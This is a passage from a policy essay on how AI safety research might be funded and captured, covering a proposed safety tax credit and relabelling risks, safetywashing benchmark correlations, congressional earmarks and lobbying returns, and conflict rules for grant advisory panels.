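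*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) models its research credit on the tax credit in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, Arbel notes, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Arbel expects a safety credit to similarly influence research directors when they decide which team gets more engineers or chips. This is a fair reply to the objection that frontier developers don't need a credit because they can easily raise capital. A rich company can still give its safety team very little, and Arbel says that OpenAI's team ended up with 1% or 2% of the computing power instead of the promised 20%.

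The comparison is less helpful for defining safety research. The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, notes that drug research has clear regulatory endpoints, which AI safety research lacks. The draft proposed starting with broad categories of spending that the IRS can verify, such as alignment research, staff training and testing against attacks, and refining them as the field matures. But those refinements would go through the same rule-making process in which companies got the discovery test removed from the existing credit. By then, companies claiming under the broad categories would stand to lose money if the categories were narrowed.

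Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have two answers on political pressure. Arbel argues that credits suit a deregulatory period because they impose no compliance costs and do not ask senators to restrict American companies. In their draft, as Narotzki describes it, they present tax measures as an alternative to regulation, which they consider vulnerable to lobbying and capture. The first answer explains why a credit might pass, but one that passes because the industry has no reason to fight it may still define safety research loosely. The second is hard to reconcile with the research credit's record. Narotzki also lists lobbying for weaker standards among the difficulties they acknowledge.

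Companies have more reason to oppose penalties than any other part of such a package. The abstract of the 2025 draft, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, lists four mechanisms, including escalating tax penalties. The abstract of the 2026 article lists three, and the only sanction is the recapture of tax benefits.

Arbel concedes that the most serious objection to a subsidy is the difficulty of telling safety work from general development. He and Eyal-Cohen would require attestation and audits. According to a machine-generated summary of Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) on his website, the IRS could also draw on its experience with research claims, demand detailed documentation and use emerging industry benchmarks. Arbel doubts that companies would cheat. He argues that they already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert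 a modest safety subsidy would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputations.

With relabelling, a company does the research it had already planned, but its tax department classifies more of it as safety research and the credit goes up. The company doesn't have to divert money meant for safety to capabilities, as in the last argument. Relabelling is rational for a profitable company, and the risk to its reputation is small as long as its tax return is confidential.

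### From proposals to bills

Neither proposal appears to have led to a bill for a safety research credit. The most similar bill is by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, described in FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. Companies could claim 30% of the cost of training employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee each year. In-house teaching on AI ethics would count, but safety research would not.

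In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask companies to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, so the bill's prospects were poor. But if a duty of care became law, a safety credit would partly pay companies for doing what the law already required.

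### Safety work that also sells

Much of the work in the eight areas has both commercial and public uses. Training on human feedback is the clearest case. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it also makes the model more helpful and pleasant to use, which customers pay for. One training run can do both, so there is no natural way to split its cost between safety and product development.

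In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offer a way to measure the overlap. They asked whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks, measure anything apart from a model's general capability. They reduced the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

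A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Kind of work | What a company gains from it | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
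| Matching human preferences | More helpful answers | 78.7% on MT-Bench, 62.1% on Chatbot Arena |
| Avoiding common false beliefs | More accurate answers | 81.2% on TruthfulQA |
| Supervising models that know more than their supervisors | Better results on hard questions | 77.7% on GPQA, 88.8% on QuALITY |
| Resisting "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | Less misuse of its products | −28.4% to −42.8% on three kinds of attack |
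| Withholding knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | Little that customers pay for | −81.1% to −87.5% on three sets of questions |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Easier debugging | No test |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a developer can raise them simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They attribute it partly to public relations and partly to researchers who describe their work as safety research to please funders. A tax credit would give companies another reason to present capability gains this way.

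The figures suggest that one heading can contain very different work. The memo's "AI security" covers protection against both adversarial attacks and unauthorised access. Research on jailbreaks improves resistance to adversarial attacks, which capability alone does not, so it is a good candidate for a subsidy. Preventing model theft also protects the public, since a thief could remove the safeguards, but a company would guard its models without a credit because they are among its most valuable assets.

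Reliability testing raises a similar problem. Hospitals and software companies both want models that do not invent facts, and a developer whose model does will lose customers. Scores on the test of false beliefs had an 81.2% correlation with capability, which suggests that ordinary progress would bring much of the improvement anyway. Tests for rare and catastrophic failures have less commercial value, because few customers will encounter one. A definition based on the purpose of the test would have to separate these two kinds of test, even though the same engineers may run both on the same model in the same week.

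The study did not cover interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability spending may be easier to identify in a company's accounts than spending on preference training, since a separate team with its own budget can do the work. But engineers can use the results to fix a weak product as well as to catch a deceptive one. Excluding all work with a commercial use would therefore exclude some of the research that supporters of the credit most want, while accepting any work with a safety use would admit most of a developer's training budget.

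The correlations would reveal some misleading claims, but they would not work well as the Treasury's dividing line, because they measure benchmarks and the IRS has to classify projects. A cheap project may improve a score that tracks capability while finding a real flaw. The choice of formula also affects the result. Ren and colleagues examined two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For the same models answering the same questions, one measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%. The models, which included Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old, and the team advises developers to reassess benchmarks as training methods change.

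*Anti-Regulatory AI*, a 2025 paper on how companies use "AI safety" against oversight, draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways to reduce a law's burden, avoiding its effect and changing the law, mainly by lobbying. Companies could do the equivalent of either with a safety tax credit, by reporting more of their work under the existing definition of safety research or by getting the Treasury to widen that definition.

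### How Chinese firms met a research threshold

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measurement of relabelling, using confidential corporate tax returns to study China's InnoCom programme. From 2008, the programme taxed high-tech firms' profits at 15% instead of the normal 25% if their research spending exceeded a fixed share of their sales: 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

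A medium-sized firm with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3 million would need to raise its research spending to 4 million to reach the threshold. If it did, and met the programme's other conditions, its tax would fall from 2.5 million yuan to 1.5 million. It could spend another million on research, or it could try to claim a million yuan of office costs as research.

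The researchers found far more firms reporting research spending just above each threshold than a smooth distribution would predict. They used firms that the incentive had not affected before 2008 to check that the tax cut was the cause. They estimate that in 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by 25% among large firms, 17% among medium-sized firms and 10% among small ones.

Chen and colleagues used Chinese accounting rules to see how much of the reported research was real. Firms in China report research as part of administrative expenses, so a firm that relabels office costs as research will show a matching fall in its other administrative expenses. They found a sharp drop in those expenses exactly at the thresholds, but no sign that firms were also shifting other kinds of cost or changing the timing of sales.

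The drop shows that relabelling took place, but not how much. To estimate the amount, the team built a model in which each firm chooses between doing more research and relabelling, and fitted it to the tax data. They estimated that, on average, 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, and tax enforcement differs between China and the United States, so it is not a reliable estimate for American AI developers. It does show that relabelling can be large even when firms have to apply for the tax break and undergo a special audit.

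Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary credit, which has no threshold at which a little extra spending brings a large reward, gets more research for the money when firms can't easily relabel. When relabelling is easy, a threshold may do better, because the government can concentrate its inspectors on the few firms that apply. A credit restricted to frontier developers would have very few claimants with or without a threshold, so the IRS could examine all of them every year if it had examiners who understood the work.

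### How the definition changes the credit

The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation may itself contain a threshold. The memo requires a company to spend more than it did the year before, but does not make clear whether the 25% applies only to the increase or to all qualifying spending. Haykel's example suggests that it applies to all of it. An imaginary developer called Matrix has $40 million of qualifying spending, and its credit is 25% of that, or $10 million. The example gives no figure for the previous year, which would be needed if only the increase counted.

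The example also confuses a credit with an exemption by calling the $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A $10 million credit cuts the company's tax by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax saves only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the qualifying spending. The figures below treat the $10 million as a credit because both documents propose a 25% credit.

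In an illustrative example, a developer spends $300 million one year and $400 million the next on work that nearly everyone would accept as safety research. Under a wide definition that also counts preference training, product reliability and the protection of its models, its spending rises from $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

| How the company counts safety research | Last year | This year | 25% of the increase | 25% of all spending |
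|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly in both years | $300m | $400m | $25m | $100m |
| Widely in both years | $1,500m | $2,000m | $125m | $500m |
| Narrowly last year, widely this year | $300m | $2,000m | $425m | $500m |

The company does the same research in all three rows. If the credit covers only the increase in spending, the wide definition is worth an extra $100 million. Mixing the definitions is worth $400 million more than the narrow count, because $1,200 million of old spending is now counted as new. This could happen without fraud in the first year of a credit, because the company would have had no tax reason to count its safety spending separately before then. It would have to reconstruct the earlier figure, and every dollar it left out would add 25 cents to its credit.

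If the credit covers all spending, mixing the definitions does not raise the amount above $500 million, but it can still determine whether the company gets anything. Suppose safety spending falls the following year, from $400 million to $300 million on the narrow definition and from $2,000 million to $1,500 million on the wide one. The company should not qualify, but if it compares last year's narrow figure with this year's wide one, it can report a rise from $400 million to $1,500 million and claim $375 million.

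The condition of spending more than last year then works much like a Chinese threshold. A company that spent $300 million in both years receives nothing, but if it can classify another $1 million as safety research this year, it receives a little over $75 million. Haykel defends the condition as a way to reward new investment rather than subsidise existing work. Under the Matrix calculation it would do both, since a company that met the condition would also collect the credit on its existing work.

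A credit on only the increase in spending would be cheaper and closer to both that stated aim and the existing research credit. But if the benchmark were the previous year's spending, a company that permanently raised its safety spending by $100 million would get $25 million only once, because the higher level would become its new benchmark. A company could also cut its spending one year and get a credit for restoring it the next.

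Neither version corrects the imbalance that the proposal is meant to address. If a developer's research budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion and its safety spending rises from $500 million to $800 million, the share going to safety falls from 5% to 4%. The company would still receive $75 million if the credit applied only to the increase in safety spending, or $200 million if it applied to all safety spending. Requiring safety's share to rise would fit the aim better, though companies could then dispute what counts toward the total research budget as well as what counts as safety spending.

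### Four remedies and who would write them

Congress could require a company to recalculate last year's spending under this year's definition. That would remove the $425 million claim in the example, and it is hard to see a good argument against it. The company would have to reclassify last year's projects from its own records, which an examiner could check only by asking for them. The rule would not fix a definition that was too broad in both years, and the Treasury would still write that definition, with the usual comment period.

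**Outside certification.** A body with technical staff could decide which projects qualify before a company claims the credit. China moved in this direction in 2008, when it replaced local science officials with a joint process involving two national ministries and the tax authority, and Chen and colleagues say that enforcement improved. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft from June 2026 that would establish the centre in law, authorise $100 million a year for it and have it write voluntary standards for AI security. Later that month, a House committee advanced a separate bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

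Congress would have to give the centre the new job of certifying research for tax purposes. If the Treasury were only allowed to consult the centre, as the memo would allow it to consult NIST, tax officials might still make the scientific judgements. *Carbon Shelters*, an article in the California Law Review, describes how this happened with clean energy tax credits. Congress made the Treasury and the IRS, rather than an agency with scientific expertise, responsible for measuring greenhouse gas emissions because they run the credits.

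Private certifiers could start sooner, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers paid them. The standard would also need frequent revision. For the related credit for customers, Arbel suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. Updates would keep the standard current, but each one would also give companies a chance to influence it. They would have good reason to try, since in his example customers might get a 10% tax credit for buying a certified AI service but not for buying a rival's uncertified one.

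The memo's publication requirement would let outsiders see some of the research the public had paid for, and other developers could use the findings. But a paper does not show what the work cost, so readers could not tell whether it came from a $2 million project or was the only published part of a $200 million claim. Haykel leaves the standard for publication to the authorities running the credit, and the company would presumably propose its own redactions for security. An official who wanted to overrule those redactions would need to know enough about the research to judge the danger of publishing it.

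Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety evaluation's correlation with general capability. As a condition of the credit, the Treasury could require companies to publish this correlation along with a paper wherever a benchmark exists. This would work better than relying on companies to heed the warnings that come with a benchmark. For instance, one version of a test for social bias has a 76.8% correlation with general capability. Its creators presented it only as a comparison for the version that does measure bias, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind cited it as a safety metric.

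**Disclosure of each project.** The company could publish a list of the projects in its claim, giving each one's cost, its heading and how the company classified the same work the year before. Outside researchers could then see if, for example, "alignment" meant $900 million of preference training and $20 million of work on deception, or if a company had renamed a project. This seems the most useful of the four remedies because it would help to expose bad definitions as well as false claims. Congress would have to make disclosure a condition of the credit, and the IRS would have to design the form. Companies would object that the list would reveal their research plans to rivals, and corporate tax departments have already resisted giving the IRS more detail in private. Delaying publication by a year or two would partly answer the objection about rivals, and the IRS could still use the full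 list immediately.

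## How earmarks direct research money and what lobbying for them returns

Companies cannot receive earmarks, so a frontier developer that wanted to use them would have to work through an eligible organization, most likely a university.

Universities began seeking earmarks in the late 1970s, when the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists to get federal money for a centre on nutrition and ageing. The lobbyists then offered the same service to other universities. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) reports that academic earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, almost 10% of federal funding for university research.

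### From a university's request to an agency's payment

Suppose a university wants $2 million to equip a laboratory that will test AI models for deception. In January, its administrators and their lobbyist decide which requests have the best chance and whom to approach, usually the representative for the university's district or a senator from its state. They start lobbying in the spring. For fiscal 2027, representatives had until 19 March 2026 and senators until 9 April to submit projects for the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which covers the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

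The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Member Community Project Funding Request Guide* (2026) requires the member's office to give the university's legal name, a detailed budget, evidence of local support and a reason why the project is a good use of public money. The office must also show a "federal nexus", meaning that the project serves the purposes of a federal law. For NIST money, the laboratory's work would have to match one of NIST's statutory functions.

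The committees choose among the requests, and the two chambers settle their differences before the final vote. The chosen university is then assured of selection, but *Guidance for FY27 Congressionally Directed Spending Requests*, from Senator Kaine's office, says recipients must still apply through the agency's normal process once the bill is law. The agency can object to particular costs. NIST cannot give the money to a better laboratory elsewhere, but guidance for fiscal 2026 from Senator Booker's office limits NIST projects to equipment, initial salaries and some contracting, and requires a clear link to a NIST research programme.

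Earmarks are poorly suited to research that takes several years, because the House accepts requests for only one year's money and a university has to apply again the following January. In 2025 Congress funded the government through a year-long continuing resolution that contained no community projects, according to Representative Himes's office, so a laboratory counting on a second earmark that year would not have received one.

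### The rules since 2021

The House committee announced on 26 February 2021 that it would accept earmark requests again, according to *Community Project Funding*, a report for Congress (Lynch 2021). The earlier moratorium on earmarks rested on party rules and committee protocols (Congressional Research Service 2026), so the parties could end it without passing a law.

The table gives the main rules for fiscal 2027. They come from the House guide, Representative Castro's office's *Fiscal Year 2027 Guidance for Community Project Funding*, and two Senate Appropriations Committee documents, *General Guidance on Fiscal Year 2027 Appropriations Requests* and *Reforms and Regulations for Congressionally Directed Spending in Fiscal Year 2027*.

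| Rule | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on all earmarks | 0.5% of discretionary spending | 1% of discretionary spending |
| Requests per member | 20 across all bills | Limits vary by bill; 35 for Commerce, Justice and Science |
| For-profit recipients | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Non-profit recipients of NIST research money | Colleges and universities only | No such restriction in the general guidance |
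| Members' own finances | Member certifies that neither they nor their immediate family have a financial interest | Same |
| Publication | Member posts the recipient, purpose and certification online | Senator posts requests online; full list public at least 48 hours before a vote |

Under the House rule on non-profits, an independent AI safety institute could not get a NIST earmark, while a university laboratory funded by a frontier developer could. The committee may have had good reasons for preferring universities, but eligibility under the rule depends on a recipient's legal form, which is a weak guide to its independence from industry.

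Earmarks are also limited to eligible accounts. Neither chamber accepts them in the defence bill, and the Senate's list of eligible accounts leaves out NSF. The Senate has also closed the Department of Energy's accounts to earmarks for fiscal 2027, according to *Senate makes energy projects ineligible for earmarks* (Picon, 2026). That leaves NIST as the most obvious source of an earmark for AI safety research.

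### What universities received in fiscal 2026

Congress approved $16 billion of earmarks for fiscal 2026, including about $2 billion for colleges and universities, according to Aguilar-Smith and McCambly (2026). The consultancy Federal Budget IQ counted more than $1.7 billion for projects in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, across all types of recipients.

The $2 billion overstates what universities received for research, because earmarks often pay for buildings. Roll Call's *Labor-HHS-Education earmarks are back in House, with limits* (2026) gives two examples from West Virginia, $15 million to renovate one university's dentistry school and $15 million to build a medical simulation centre at another university. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the Labor-HHS-Education bill, obtained both. Personal ties seem to matter too. Aguilar-Smith reports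 that 24 senators requested a total of about $636 million for universities they had attended.

Some earmarks concern AI. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) lists the House's proposed projects for fiscal 2027, including $1.375 million for a Texas A&M campus to work on AI for autonomous drones, and an applied AI cybersecurity project at Hawaii Pacific University. The drone project does not look like research on making general-purpose models safer. The cybersecurity project might count under a definition as broad as the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for its tax credit. The committee's table gives each project's recipient, title, place, amount and sponsor, but not its field of research, so anyone counting earmarks for AI safety, security or trustworthy AI would have to judge each project from a short title.

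### What lobbying for earmarks returns

De Figueiredo and Silverman chose earmarks because they make the returns to lobbying unusually easy to measure. An earmark has a dollar value and a named recipient. Most universities are non-profits that may not fund political action committees, so lobbying is nearly their only way to influence Congress. Since 1995, federal law has required organisations to disclose what they spend on lobbying. Universities outside the top 50 to 100 for research spend almost all of their lobbying money on seeking earmarks.

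The 2002 working paper covers 2,382 non-profit and public institutions from 1997 to 1999. Few lobbied in any year. Those that lobbied spent an average of $125,726 a year on it and received an average of $1.92 million in earmarks, about $15 for every dollar spent. But some of them would have received earmarks without lobbying, because their senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee.

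The researchers therefore estimated the effect of lobbying separately for universities with and without a committee member, allowing for factors such as department quality, university size and whether there was a medical school. For an otherwise average university that spent $125,726 on lobbying, their model predicts an earmark of $110,000 with no committee member, $1.61 million with one on the Senate committee only, and $2.88 million with one on the House committee only.

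A university may also lobby harder in years when it has an attractive project, so a simple comparison would credit lobbying with money that the project would have attracted anyway. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects how much a university lobbies but has no other connection to its earmarks. De Figueiredo and Silverman used two. The first was the university's overhead rate, the percentage added to its federal research grants to pay for buildings and administration. A university with a higher rate has more money to spend on lobbying, and politicians are unlikely to know the rate. The second was the university's lobbying in the previous year, since congressional staff and lobbyists told the researchers that requests did not carry over from one year to the next.

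With these instruments, universities represented on the Senate committee received $11 to $17 for each dollar spent on lobbying, and those represented on the House committee received $20 to $36. For universities represented on neither, the researchers could not distinguish the return from zero.

Both instruments, overhead rates and last year's lobbying, are open to doubt. Earmarks usually carry overhead, so a university with a high rate has more reason to want one. It might pursue the earmark in ways that do not appear in lobbying disclosures, such as a call from its president, and the estimate would wrongly attribute the result to lobbying. Last year's lobbying is a good instrument only if it creates no goodwill that carries over to this year. The researchers checked this by looking at universities that had just begun to lobby, but only two of those were in the districts of House committee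 members. When they dropped last year's lobbying and relied on overhead rates alone, the estimates roughly doubled. Having a committee member mattered in all their tests, but the dollar figures are much less certain.

The journal version of *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman 2006) reports that a university that lobbies 10% more gets 2.8% more in earmarks if its representative sits on the House Appropriations Committee, and 3.5% more if one of its senators sits on the Senate committee. Other universities gain little or nothing from lobbying more.

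For a university that spends $100,000 on lobbying and receives $2 million in earmarks, these percentages work out as follows.

| Representation | Extra lobbying | Extra earmarks | Return per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member on the House committee | $10,000 | $56,000 | $5.60 |
| Member on the Senate committee | $10,000 | $70,000 | $7.00 |
| Neither | $10,000 | Little or nothing | About zero |

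The return depends heavily on how much the university already receives in earmarks. If it received $500,000, an extra dollar of lobbying would bring in only $1.40 or $1.75. The university also has to spend this money on the project, so it is not profit.

The 2002 returns of $20 to $36 per dollar look much larger than those in the table, but they are averages over the whole lobbying budget, while the table shows what one more dollar brings in. At those averages, $100,000 of lobbying would account for $2 million to $3.6 million, which is all of this university's earmarks or more. In the working paper, the estimated return on one more dollar was only $1.29 with a House committee member and $1.00 with a Senate one. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first part of the budget, perhaps because a committee member who wants to help a local university mainly needs to know what it wants. Even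 the averages are far below the $220 per dollar often quoted for lobbying on the 2004 tax holiday.

Congress has since capped earmarks and made requests public, so the 1990s figures may not apply today. But committee seats still seem to help. Roll Call found that senior Republicans on the appropriations committee dominated the list of top earmarkers in the House's fiscal 2026 bills.

The working paper also suggests that earmarks are unlikely to fund the strongest AI laboratories. Universities with doctoral programmes received about $600,000 more in earmarks than others, but a university received about $50,000 less for each top-ranked department it had. Leading research universities may prefer to compete for grants, where their reputations help them.

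### Soft earmarks

Members of Congress can also favour a field of research without naming a recipient. The Senate committee accepts requests for wording that will "direct, encourage, or urge" an agency to do something. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Guidance Overview* (2026) describes similar requests, which cannot direct money to a particular entity. Both chambers accept these language requests for the defence bill, although they do not accept earmarks for it. Committees can also use the requests to influence NSF.

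Such wording usually appears in the report accompanying a spending bill. The report does not have the force of law, but agencies tend to follow it because the same committees will decide their budgets the next year. For fiscal 2026, the explanatory statement on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* says that language in the House and Senate reports "should be complied with" unless the statement or the act provides otherwise.

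The same year's agreement directed NSF not to cut any of its research directorates by more than 5% from the 2024 level. COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences, credits advocacy by scientists for this limit in its *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). COSSA has an interest in showing that advocacy works, but the example shows how much money one sentence in an agreement can protect. Senators also wanted 17% of NSF's research funding to go, as far as practicable, to states in EPSCoR, a programme for places that have historically received little federal research money. The wording, quoted in the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), names no university, but senators from those states know which ones will benefit.

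The best evidence on whether soft earmarks affect how research money is spent comes from medicine. *Political influence behind the veil of peer review* (Hegde, 2008) examines the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has a reputation for choosing projects on merit. Hegde read 20 years of reports from the House and Senate subcommittees that set the NIH's budget. The House subcommittee never used its reports to direct the NIH to fund a particular institution, and the Senate subcommittee did so only twice, for Iowa State University and West Virginia University. But the reports contained many instructions about diseases and lines of research.

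Hegde then analysed every NIH grant to 8,310 outside institutions and companies from 1984 to 2003. States with a lot of medical research might be more likely to have a member on the subcommittee, so he adjusted for this by following the same recipients over many years. Each additional member on the House subcommittee was associated with a 5.9% increase in NIH funding for the institutions that member represented. The increase was 8.8% for state universities and 10.3% for small businesses. Hegde attributes about $0.9 billion of the $20 billion in grants awarded in 2003 to this influence.

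The extra money went to fields in which the represented institutions were relatively weak. Institutions in the bottom half of a field's grant recipients gained 3.6% to 6.4% in that field, while those with strong programmes gained nothing extra. Peer review alone concentrates money on the strongest groups, so members of Congress partly offset its effect. The small-business figures also show that soft earmarks, unlike ordinary ones, can benefit companies.

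This is evidence of influence by legislators, which Hegde attributes to their desire to help their constituents. But a member may join the subcommittee just as research in the home state is growing for other reasons, which would make the seat look more valuable than it is. Following the same institutions over time does not fully rule this out.

The reports do contain at least one clear case of private advocacy. In the report for fiscal 1984, the House subcommittee described hearing "very moving testimony" from patients with a rare skin disease and from parents of affected children. It directed NIH to spend part of its increased budget on expanding research on the disease, and to report back before the next year's hearings. Hegde and Bhaven Sampat studied lobbying by disease groups in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science*. But disease groups are an imperfect guide to what AI companies would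 do. They generally want more research on their disease, whatever it finds, while a developer may care more about which questions researchers ask about its products.

Hegde also quotes a passage closer to that situation, from the House report for fiscal 1996. It praised the federal alcohol institute's plan to fund research on moderate drinking, and urged work on alcohol's effects "on cardiovascular health and longevity". The passage shows that Congress can use a soft earmark to promote a question whose answer might help an industry sell its product. Drinks companies would have welcomed favourable findings, but the passage does not show that they asked for the wording or that it affected any result.

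### How a frontier developer could use this route

The rules leave a developer several ways to benefit from earmarks. Describing them here does not imply that any developer has used them.

A developer could give a university laboratory access to its models and help pay for staff, and the university could then ask for an earmark to expand the work. The public request would name the university, but the House's posting requirements do not cover the university's corporate partners. Members must certify that they and their families have no financial interest in the request. The laboratory might later spend part of the earmark on computing from the developer, though NIST's limits on contracting should keep such payments small. The House also forbids members to name brands in requests for equipment.

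If a university and a developer set up a jointly run centre as a separate non-profit, the centre could not receive NIST money through a House earmark, so the university would have to be the formal recipient. The developer could still have seats on the centre's board and a say in its research plan.

De Figueiredo and Silverman's findings may be most useful to a developer when choosing a university partner. A university cannot move to the district of an appropriations committee member, but a developer can choose a university that is already there. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that groups with other political tools, such as campaign contributions, may get higher returns from lobbying than universities do.

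A company with computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have little financial reason to seek an earmark of a few million. It would want a say in what the laboratory studies. Researchers who build their tests around one company's models may struggle to continue their work if they lose access, so they may choose questions that won't put that access at risk. This could happen without an earmark, but an earmark would give the arrangement public money and some official standing.

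Report language could affect far more research. NIST's research funding for fiscal 2026 is $1.25 billion, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. A sentence that redirected 1% of it would move $12.5 million, about nine times the proposed earmark for AI drones. A developer might ask for wording that encourages NIST to work with leading AI companies on voluntary tests. This would favour research that depends on the companies' cooperation over, say, tests that outsiders can run without permission, although the companies do have expertise that NIST needs. The agency would still choose the projects, with input from its reviewers and advisers on grants, so the developer could not be sure of the result.

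### The case for letting Congress choose

Defenders of earmarks usually argue that Congress has the constitutional power to spend public money and that its members, unlike peer reviewers, answer to voters. Critics of peer review also argue that it concentrates money in a few elite universities, whose scientists sit on the panels, and favours safe projects that fit accepted beliefs. If most experts in AI safety have ties to frontier developers, a legislator could use an earmark to support a university group that the developers dislike and that reviewers with the same ties might not fund.

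Opponents have a strong argument about the quality of the choices, since a legislator's seat on the right committee is not evidence that a local laboratory is good. They also point to corruption. A Senate resolution printed in the Congressional Record (2025) calls for a permanent ban on earmarks and cites the convictions of several former members and lobbyists for related crimes. Publishing earmark requests makes some abuses easier to catch, because anyone can see which senator asked for a project, who would receive the money and for what purpose, and can then look up what the university spent on lobbying.

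That defence is much weaker for soft earmarks. The posting rules apply to requests for named projects, so the public can read the final wording of a report but cannot tell who asked for it. Members already submit their language requests to the House committee through a database, with a signed letter. The committee could also require them to post those requests online, with the name of any company or group that proposed the wording.

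## How advisory panels and company co-funding shape competitive grants

An agency that runs a grant competition sets its research priorities, writes a call for proposals and ranks the applications. Companies can influence all three stages, but the strictest conflict-of-interest rules apply to the ranking.

Suppose the National Science Foundation has $20 million for AI safety. After hearing from outside experts, its officials decide to concentrate on deception in language models rather than on independent tests of commercial products, and programme staff write a call for applications on that subject. Reviewers score 100 applications, and officials fund the best 15. A reviewer who wanted to help a frontier developer might change one or two of those awards, but someone who had persuaded officials to leave product testing out of the call would have affected all 15. The reviewers could not correct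 the omission, because nobody would have applied to test products.

### Where the conflict rules apply

Conflicts of interest are easiest to spot once there are applicants. An official can then check whether a reviewer works with an applicant or owns shares in a company that would benefit, and can exclude that reviewer from judging the application. *Changes at NIH give political appointees greater power* (Allen, 2025) reports that the NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, screens the outside scientists on its review panels this way. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, asks assessors to declare their interests and decides whether each is an actual conflict, a perceived one or none. UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* says that knowing an applicant does not disqualify an assessor, since people in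 the same field often know each other.

When a panel debates whether research on deception matters more than product testing, there are no applicants whose ties to its members could be checked. The main US criminal statute on officials' conflicts of interest covers many outside advisers, but it applies only to "particular matters", and a broad discussion of research policy usually isn't one. Even when the matter is narrow enough, an ethics regulation lets advisory committee members take part despite their outside jobs, as long as the matter affects their employer only as one of a class. A developer's employee could therefore advise on a programme that would affect all AI developers alike. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer, which is an important limit because AI companies often pay their staff partly in equity.

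An official can also waive a disqualifying interest by certifying in writing that the government's need for the adviser outweighs the risk. Anyone may ask for a copy of the waiver, although the adviser's financial disclosure form is usually confidential. The agency can instead appoint someone openly as an industry representative. The conflict statute does not cover these members because their job is to present the industry's view.

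### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, if they include people from outside the federal government. The agency must write a charter for the committee, choose members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view, and take steps to prevent any special interest from inappropriately influencing the advice. It must also announce meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, keep minutes, and release the committee's papers.

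The balance requirement leaves agencies wide discretion. The Act does not limit how many company employees can serve on a panel or define which points of view must be represented. An agency might appoint people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and call the panel balanced because the three companies compete, even though all three might prefer to avoid independent testing of their products. Judges have been reluctant to decide such disputes, and some have concluded that the Act gives them no standard to apply.

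The openness rules also have gaps. Agencies can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or personal information, and routinely do so when reviewers rank grant applications. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee can usually meet in private. The Act does not apply when an official calls a company's chief scientist for advice, or when a trade association sends the government an unsolicited report, as the sugar industry did in the US in 1969.

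### How the sugar industry helped write a call on tooth decay

In 1971 the National Institute of Dental Research (NIDR), part of the NIH, published the first call for its National Caries Program, which aimed to eradicate tooth decay (caries) within a decade. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reconstructs the sugar industry's part in planning the program from the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who sat on the scientific advisory board of the industry's research foundation.

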